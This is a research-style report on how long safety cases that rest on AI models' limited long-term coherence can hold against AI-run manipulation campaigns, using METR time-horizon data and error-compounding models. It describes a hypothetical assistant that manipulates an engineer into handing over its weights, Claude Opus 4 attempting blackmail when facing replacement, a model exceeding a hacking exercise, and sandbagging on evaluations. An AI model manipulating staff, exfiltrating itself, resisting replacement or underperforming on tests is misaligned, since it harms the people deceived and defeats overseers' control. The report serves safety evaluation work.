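# How long safety claims based on AI's limited long-term coherence can hold against manipulation

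## The claim that an AI cannot sustain a manipulation campaign

A manipulation campaign is a planned series of contacts, over days or weeks, in which one party tries to change what a person believes or does, against that person's interests. Fraudsters and intelligence services run such campaigns. AI safety researchers ask whether an AI system could run one.

Suppose an AI company gives its staff an assistant for coding and research, and training has left the assistant with a goal its developers did not intend. One engineer can grant access to internal systems. In the first week, the assistant clears a backlog of failed experiments for her and learns from her passing remarks that she has a deadline and finds the security team slow. In the second week, it mentions that it could trace faults faster with access to the system logs, and she grants it. By the third week, it is reminding her of the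 hours it has saved and describing the monitoring of its work as a source of delay. In the fourth week, it asks for its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, saying it needs them to run a safety check. Anyone who has that file can run the model outside the company's control.

The example adapts a scenario that Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues describe in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025). To sustain the campaign, the assistant seems to need to remember what it has told the engineer, give a consistent reason for wanting access, and keep track of what she believes. A system that forgets or contradicts itself would expose the manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 "probably lack the capability for sustained real-world manipulation campaigns".

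The claim that an AI cannot sustain a manipulation campaign assumes a coherence limit, a length of activity beyond which an AI agent loses track of its plan or its facts, or becomes inconsistent. A developer who offers this limit as a reason to think a system is safe is making a coherence claim. If the limit increases as models improve, the claim has a shelf life, which is how long the developer's evidence continues to support it after the claim is made. The shelf life depends on exactly what the developer claims and on the kind of argument the claim belongs to.

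### Safety cases and four ways to argue them

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an AI system is safe enough for a given use. The practice is older than modern AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use it, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it now appears in the safety policies of leading AI developers. In the version that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer estimates the probability that its AI systems cause a catastrophe during a fixed "deployment window" and shows that it falls below a threshold, for example 0.1%. To extend the window, the developer has to go through a reassessment, much as operators in other industries renew a certificate.

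Clymer and colleagues illustrate four kinds of safety argument with a robber, who stands for the AI system, and a diamond, whose theft stands for the outcome everyone wants to avoid. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In a control argument, the robber is an able thief who is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but won't, because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security firm and accepts its manager's word that the diamond is safe. The manager stands for an AI adviser that has earned at least as much credibility as human decision-makers.

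As systems grow stronger, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference. The coherence claim is an inability argument, so it holds only until systems gain the coherence they now lack. Clymer and colleagues rate the tests behind inability arguments as strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that the tests are meant to rule out.

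To build an inability argument, a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, first lists the strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm. Trying those strategies for real would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer exercises chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real thing. The developer then trains the system on the proxy tasks, typically with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to defend three assumptions: that the training is good enough to bring out any hidden ability, that the system will stay incapable for the whole deployment window even as it learns or people modify it, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people and systems it stands in for.

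The last assumption is hard to defend because of scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes or a way to divide up its work. Better scaffolding has repeatedly made existing models more capable, and a red team will rarely find the best version. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, a wide gap between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. The early language model GPT-2 had such a margin.

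### Testing a system for the ability to manipulate

Dassanayake and colleagues apply this scheme to an AI system that manipulates the staff of the company that developed it. They distinguish three kinds of manipulation: changing people's incentives through bribes or threats, persuading them with arguments or by playing on their biases, and deceiving them with false statements or omissions. A developer can argue that the system is unable to manipulate staff either directly, by showing that its attempts fail, or indirectly, by showing that it lacks the necessary skills.

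In a direct test, the developer puts the system in conditions close to its intended use, gives it a reason to manipulate people, and counts how often it succeeds. The test needs human participants, as well as results from human manipulators for comparison. Developers usually train models not to manipulate, so testers must first get around that training. They can use a version of the model trained only to follow instructions, train the model further to manipulate, or search for prompts that defeat its refusals. Dassanayake and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier studies covered only simple settings, and that nobody had yet tested a model that manipulates people in order to disable oversight, obtain sensitive data or steal its own weights.

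Their example of a passing result is 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% on each task in the test suite, over a wide range of settings and people. If the system fails every trial, the tester needs 4,603 independent trials of a task to reach that confidence, because 0.999^4603 is just below 0.01. With one success, the tester needs about 6,600. An online study could recruit that many people for a short exchange, but in a four-week campaign, 4,603 participants would spend a combined total of about 350 years on a single task. A developer who wants to rule out long campaigns will almost certainly end up testing something shorter or arguing that the system lacks the necessary skills.

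In another respect, the threshold is loose. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and an assistant at a large company may talk to a thousand people in a day. Dassanayake and colleagues also give an example of an overall goal, which is a probability of at most one in a million per year that the model gets its weights out. A bound of 0.1% on a single attempt is a thousand times weaker than that, so other arguments would have to show that the yearly risk is low enough.

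The indirect argument is that the model lacks skills a manipulator must have. Dassanayake and colleagues offer an initial list of three. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. For an assistant inside a company, this includes knowing who holds administrator rights and where the weights are stored. A test of such knowledge would contain company secrets, so Dassanayake and colleagues expect developers to build the test in-house. Strategic planning means forming a plan, changing it after a setback, and pursuing it across separate conversations and copies of the model. As evidence that a model lacks this skill, a developer could point to actions that do not match its plans, or to strategies that lapse over a long interaction. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and so predict how they will react. Models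 of the time often made mistakes about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another knows.

The coherence claim is a narrow version of the planning argument, and it shares a weakness that Dassanayake and colleagues see in all indirect arguments. It depends on a theory of which skills manipulation requires. If a model can manipulate people without the skills it lacks, the conclusion is wrong even when every test result is accurate. They point out that a model with a strong theory of mind but poor planning might manipulate people well enough in short interactions. They recommend direct tests wherever possible, with indirect arguments as a supplement. They also recommend a buffer between the measured capability and the level at which the claim fails, because new tools, further training or better scaffolding can raise a model's abilities after its release.

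A model that recognises when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might also underperform on purpose to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. To detect this, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest varying the setting and the signs of monitoring, and looking for sudden jumps in performance. Testers can also add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise should make a weak model steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the skill. Testers can also force variation in the model's outputs, which makes it hard to keep failing consistently. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that none of these methods gives complete assurance yet.

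### The coherence claim in six premises

Written out in full, the coherence claim needs six premises:

1. Serious harm through manipulation takes a long campaign.
2. A long campaign takes sustained coherence.
3. The model lacks sustained coherence.
4. The tests would have shown that coherence if the model had it.
5. Nothing in the deployment supplies it from outside the model.
6. All of this stays true until the next test.

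A developer needs every one of them. Someone who is 95% sure of each premise may be only 70% sure of all six together.

Whether serious harm takes a long campaign (premise 1) depends on the kind of manipulation. Blackmail needs only a secret and one message. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. Dassanayake and colleagues treat this result as evidence of willingness more than of skill. Other harms have also come from single test runs. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Hacking runs are weak evidence about persuasion, but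 they count against any general presumption that an AI needs weeks to do damage. Studies of how far one conversation can persuade people, and reports of real fraud, are more direct evidence on the premise.

Premise 2, that a long campaign takes sustained coherence, may be false, though it sounds obvious. In the example, much of what builds up over the four weeks builds up in the engineer, who remembers that the assistant has been useful even if the assistant does not. The assistant would have done its good work in the first week anyway. A system that merely favoured wider access whenever a chance arose could achieve much of the same result without a plan. The relevant evidence is the mathematics of how errors build up over a task, along with long simulated runs in which agents bargain and deceive.

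Measurement is most advanced for premise 3, that the model lacks coherence. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. But most of the tasks are software tasks, and nobody has measured well how much shorter the horizon is for manipulation.

Whether the tests would reveal coherence (premise 4) depends on evaluation awareness and on how hard the testers tried. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a fair answer to the worry about sandbagging on ordinary long tasks. It argued that Anthropic trains its models hard for reliable performance, and that a model would find it very difficult to feign weakness against that training. This answer does not apply to manipulation, which training usually discourages. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepted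 that sandbagging is harder to rule out in tests of sabotage than in tests of mathematics or software engineering.

The deployment can supply coherence from outside the model (premise 5). An assistant may have persistent memory, which is information that it keeps and uses after a conversation ends. It may also write notes to a file or search old emails, and a human accomplice can keep track of the plan for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample inability claim on which the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". That wording is hard to meet with a claim based on limited coherence, because changes around a model can affect what it achieves. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a new scaffold for a task about speeding up code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup, more than double its result with the standard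 setup and above the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic had set. Anthropic took this as a sign that tooling was limiting some of the model's abilities. Experiments on memory and on training for long tasks show how far such additions can extend a coherence limit.

The premise that everything holds until the next test (premise 6) depends on how the doubling time compares with the interval between tests. The doubling time is how long the best time horizon takes to double. Developers' policies and the law partly set the interval between tests.

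### Three meanings of coherence

The premises use "coherence" for three different abilities. Endurance is the ability to keep track of a plan and the facts it depends on during one continuous task. Consistency of aim is the ability to pursue the same goal on separate occasions, whether or not the system remembers the earlier ones. Continuity between conversations is the ability to carry facts and plans from one conversation to the next, through persistent memory or some other record.

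The four-week campaign requires less endurance than its length suggests. If the engineer and the assistant talk for ten minutes on each of twenty working days, the campaign totals three hours and twenty minutes of conversation. A model that becomes incoherent after an hour would never reach that limit, because each conversation is so short. Without memory, though, it would not know on Tuesday what it had said on Monday. Other campaigns do require endurance, such as a fraud that a single agent runs around the clock, writing to its victim and waiting for replies.

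Consistency of aim is also distinct from memory. A model with an excellent memory but no stable aim would remember a great deal about the engineer and have no reason to exploit it. A stable aim can partly substitute for memory, because a model that reasons its way to the same goal in each new conversation will keep pushing in the same direction, if clumsily.

A developer who measures endurance on software tasks therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the model could not run a four-week campaign. The three abilities also change at different speeds. Endurance tends to grow from one model to the next, while a product team can add continuity in an afternoon by switching on a memory feature, without changing the model.

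### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on the coherence claim as stated in the six premises. This is more certain for Anthropic than for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which may have relied on something similar in their own documents. The nearest precedents are Anthropic's reports on sabotage, which the company defines as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

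In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 as unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than "tens of minutes" of autonomous action. It also judged that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions, and that it could not reliably hide what it had done on complex tasks. These judgments gave Anthropic strong reassurance about harms that need long, reliable and undetected execution, but less about one-off actions. The danger it felt least able to rule out was that the model would deliberately leak Anthropic's confidential information, which takes little skill and no sustained effort. Anthropic was not relying on the report to meet its own safety policy, since the model fell below the relevant threshold. The report also shows how quickly such a case goes out of date. Its main evidence ran to 20 August 2025,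 and by the time Anthropic finalised the report on 26 October, the company had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that the argument did not cover.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again relied in part on the model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. None of the 16 employees who answered an internal survey thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tooling. Staff named week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity as a persistent gap. Anthropic called its case for ruling out that level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model". Half a year earlier, the admitted weakness had been tasks longer than tens of minutes. The two descriptions come from different methods and do not measure quite the same thing, but together they show a clear improvement on longer tasks.

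The same report argues that an AI with a complex plan too large for one session would have to pass it to other sessions through code, messages or notes. Inside Anthropic, these are plain text that staff and automated monitors can read. This is partly a control argument, because it works only if staff or monitors read the text. It is weaker for outside users, where Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond basic reporting channels.

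Later reports rely mainly on other arguments. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to certain customers, Anthropic relied on the apparent absence of dangerous coherent goals and on deception abilities too weak to invalidate its evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, and none of their headings mentions endurance or manipulation. The leading claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

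The evaluation group METR reviewed that case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

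## How the chance of success falls as a task gets longer

Suppose a manipulation campaign has n steps, an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the campaign. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the campaign with probability pⁿ. Ten messages a day for twenty working days would make 200 steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would have a 13% chance of completing all 200. At 99.9%, the chance would be 82%.

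An agent with accuracy p on each step has an even chance of completing a campaign of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A test of 100 single steps could easily fail to distinguish a 99% accurate agent from a 99.9% accurate one, although the�second has an even chance of completing a campaign ten times as long.

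Each time the error rate halves, this length roughly doubles. For a campaign of 200 steps, the effect is as follows:

| Error rate per step | Length with an even chance of success | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 steps | 0.03% |
| 2% | 34 steps | 1.8% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 13% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 37% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 61% |

Halving the per-step error rate four times turns an agent that almost never finishes the task into one that usually does. The change is sharpest near strict thresholds, such as the 0.1% success rate that Dassanayake and colleagues use. An agent with a 4% error rate stays below that threshold, but halving its error rate once raises its success rate to nearly 18 times the threshold. A coherence limit can therefore end abruptly even when the improvement on each step looks modest.

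### The half-life model

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a skilled human would need to complete it. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. The agent then completes a task of length T with probability 2^(−T/h), where h is its half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly technical ones, about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

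In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the agent's half-life takes the square root of its chance of success. An agent with a 0.1% chance of completing a given campaign would have a 3% chance after one doubling time, 18% after two and 42% after three. The model also implies that an agent does not become more likely to fail as it works, so a manipulator that had kept its story consistent for three weeks would be no more likely to slip in the fourth week than in the first.

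Commercial users care about the part of the curve where an agent nearly always succeeds. A coherence claim depends on the other end, where the task is many times longer than the horizon and the agent nearly always fails. There, the half-life model is probably too reassuring. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter, a sign that success falls off more gradually. The pattern is clearer in people. Human participants succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where the half-life model would give 0.4%. (Ord's paper puts the prediction at 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours.)

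In February 2026, after a further analysis of METR's data, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter of 1 if the hazard rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. The parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better, but Ord concluded that the data were not enough to choose between the two curves.

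For a coherence claim, the choice of curve matters a great deal:

| Curve | Success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon | Task length at which success falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 0.1% | 10 times the horizon |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 6% | 46 times the horizon |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 9% | about 1,000 times the horizon |

For a campaign that would take a skilled human manipulator 160 hours, the agent's chance of success passes the 0.1% threshold when its horizon for manipulation reaches 16 hours under the half-life model, three and a half hours under the Weibull curve, or about ten minutes under the log-logistic curve. These figures are extrapolations, since a few hundred tasks are too few to measure success rates as low as 0.1%. But a developer who assumes the half-life model without checking could overestimate the buffer a hundredfold.

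These curves are averages over many tasks, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such averages can mislead. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. An agent's successes on long tasks will then come mostly from tasks with a lower hazard, so the average curve flattens and the hazard seems to fall when it does not. The same curve is even compatible with a hazard that rises within each task. If tasks differ in this way, the agent's chance of completing a long manipulation campaign would depend on how hard manipulation is per hour of work, which an average over software tasks cannot show.

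To test whether the hazard changes during a task, Zhao used tasks that the same agent had attempted several times. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. For the strongest models in METR's data, succeeding twice was typically only as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the hazard rises as the task goes on. The evidence is fragile, because although the pattern held for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, it disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks with times measured on real people. The pattern may also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs.

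If the hazard rises during a task, long campaigns would be harder to sustain, but the coherence limit would also stop protecting against them more suddenly as the horizon grows. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to the time elapsed, roughly as Zhao's estimates from the newer data suggest. Doubling the horizon would then raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 18% for a particular campaign, compared with 3% if the hazard were constant.

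### Recovery from errors and errors that breed errors

The simple models assume that an agent never repairs a mistake. If it instead catches nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, an agent with 99% accuracy per step performs like one with 99.9%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. Developers can also train models to recover from mistakes.

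The target of a manipulation campaign may help the agent recover from some of its mistakes. People are used to chatbots making honest mistakes, so an engineer who catches her assistant in a contradiction may accept its apology. The agent cannot recover from other mistakes, such as a request so odd that she reports it to the security team. The rate of these unrecoverable mistakes limits a campaign, and a test that stops at the first inconsistency will overstate that rate.

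Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, which shortens the horizon. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

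To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a history full of errors makes another error more likely. They also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar, though this estimate relied on judgement.

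Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting older turns from the history also reduced it. A coherence claim therefore can't rely on every slip making a false story less consistent. If a developer measured a coherence limit with reasoning switched off, a user could remove this weakness by switching reasoning on.

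Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Even the largest models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the error rate were constant, these results would imply accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would let GPT-5 add about five times as many numbers as Claude Sonnet 4.

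Adding numbers is a poor proxy for manipulation. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because an agent in the real world also has to choose among many possible actions. But their task is stricter than a conversation in one way, because any error counts as a failure, even if the model later corrects it.

### Failures that become less coherent

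*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the best theoretical reason to expect a coherence claim to last. The researchers studied whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran each model on the same question or task at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes (error = bias² + variance). A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that switches between several answers has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

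They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

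Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones with similar accuracy. The questions themselves may partly explain this pattern. As *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can, whichever model produces it.

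On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' errors. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. As the networks that imitated an optimiser got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right target than at reaching it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. If they are right, models could become far more capable without pursuing goals as steadily as a self-directed manipulation campaign seems to need.

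Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as errors become rare. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.40, half of it from variance, and a newer model has an error of 0.04, nine-tenths of it from variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 90%, but variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.036. For someone the newer model is trying to deceive, it is steadier than the older one. RobertM makes a similar point in a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, agreed in reply that the measure is separate from the overall error rate and from how consistent a model is when it succeeds. He added that AI companies are working very hard to reduce overall error. In their own summary, Hägele and colleagues note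 that bias and variance both fall as models grow.

What the result implies also depends on whose goal the manipulation serves. Hägele and colleagues count any departure from what the model is supposed to do as error. If a fraudster instructs a model to deceive someone, the deception is the intended task and lower error means a more successful fraud, so their finding offers no reassurance about that case. It is more relevant to a model that manipulates people for a goal of its own, since such a goal would show up as bias. Sohl-Dickstein argues that if bias is very low, any unintended goal is unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. This is some evidence that a model would not pursue a consistent goal of its own, but almost no evidence that it could not sustain a long manipulation.

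Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging answers to the same question reduces variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of answers. They doubt that this helps much with actions in the real world, which an agent often cannot undo. Conversation is a partial exception because an agent can write ten drafts of a message and send the most consistent one, although it cannot take the message back once the target has read it.

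### Many attempts

The calculations so far cover a single campaign against one person, but an AI system can run many at once. If each campaign succeeds with probability q and the outcomes are independent, at least one of N campaigns succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With a 1% chance per target and 500 targets, that probability is 99%, and the expected number of successes is five. At 0.1% per target, the system would need 4,603 targets to have a 99% chance of at least one success, which is also the number of trials in Dassanayake and colleagues' test. A model that only just meets their standard would therefore probably succeed at least once if it targeted that many people.

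Independence is a strong assumption when copies of one model make all the attempts. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Campaigns against different people may be less alike, because people vary more than repeated runs of one task, but a weak cover story could still fail with everyone. In the extreme case, all 500 campaigns succeed or fail together, and the chance of any success is 1%. The expected number of victims is still five, because there is a 1% chance of 500 victims.

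Detection lowers the chance of success more. Suppose the system approaches people one at a time, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting someone who can stop all the rest. Its chance of succeeding before that happens is q/(q + d(1 − q)), where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failed attempt raises an alert. If q is 1%, the system's chance of success is 9% instead of 99%. If only one failure in a hundred raises an alert, it is 50%.

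Early failures are especially useful to the defender because they can expose the method before any campaign has done harm. They help less if the system approaches all 500 people in the same week, since an alert in the fourth week may come too late for the others. They also help less when the targets are unconnected. Inside a company, one report can lead the security team to switch off the assistant for everyone, but fraud victims are usually strangers to each other, and no developer can switch off an open model running on a criminal's own computers. A developer who relies on early detection is making a control argument and needs evidence of how often people notice and report failed attempts, and how quickly someone acts on the reports.

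## Measured task lengths and the expiry dates they imply

To estimate when a coherence claim will expire, a developer needs to know an AI's current time horizon and how fast it is growing. Most of the evidence on both comes from METR and describes software work, so the developer also has to judge how far the figures apply to manipulating people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and timing them as they complete it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For most tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

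An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its shorter 80% horizon. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, the horizon for any success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

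The curve averages over large differences between tasks of the same length. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in hours of human work, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. It might also work all night on a harder task and fail. A developer who claims that a model cannot sustain a deception for a month therefore has to estimate how many hours of work a skilled human manipulator would put into that month, then compare that estimate with the model's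 horizon.

Under METR's definition, repetition doesn't make a task longer. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

### The record up to May 2026

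In March 2025, METR reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its estimates with Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The first five rows of the table below come from that revision. The sixth is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
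|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends heavily on the trend's start date. In the revised figures, it is 196 days when the trend is measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Using the longest of these instead of the shortest would more than double the time a developer expects a coherence claim to hold.

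The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the suite, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

Long tasks were scarce in both versions. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were also only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. The topics of these 14 tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

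In early 2026, the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks could measure. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half that in February. It solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks. From then until November, developers had no public measurement to check a safety claim that depended on whether a model's horizon was 20 hours or 60.

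### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. A naive extrapolation of the trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027, which implies a horizon of 40 to 50 hours in late November 2026 at the same doubling rate.

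Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and some have no clear right answer. The models did worse on these open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weakness appears on tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to such tasks.

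A manipulator seldom gets clear and immediate feedback either, so this finding may support coherence claims more than anything else in the update. How strongly it supports them depends on how closely manipulation resembles the tasks on which models lag.

### A formula for shelf life

Suppose a skilled human manipulator would need L hours of work to complete a campaign, and an AI agent has a horizon of h hours on software tasks. The agent's horizon for manipulation is k times shorter, or h/k, where k is the transfer factor. If the agent's risk of failure is constant, as in the half-life model, its chance of completing the campaign is 2^(−kL/h).

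The developer decides to tolerate a chance of success of at most q. The agent passes that limit when its software horizon reaches kL/log₂(1/q). If the horizon doubles every d months, this happens after

d × log₂[kL / (h × log₂(1/q))]

months. That is the claim's shelf life. A negative result means that the claim has already expired.

Suppose a campaign takes 160 hours (four weeks of full-time work), the agent's software horizon is 40 hours, the transfer factor is 10 and the tolerated chance is 50%. The agent would then need a software horizon of 1,600 hours, 40 times its current one. Reaching that would take 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, so the claim would expire in June 2028. METR's interval for the doubling time gives a range of 11 to 26 months.

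The results for other values, in months from 20 November 2026, are:

| Tolerated chance of success | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| 10% | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 1% | expired | 9 | 21 |
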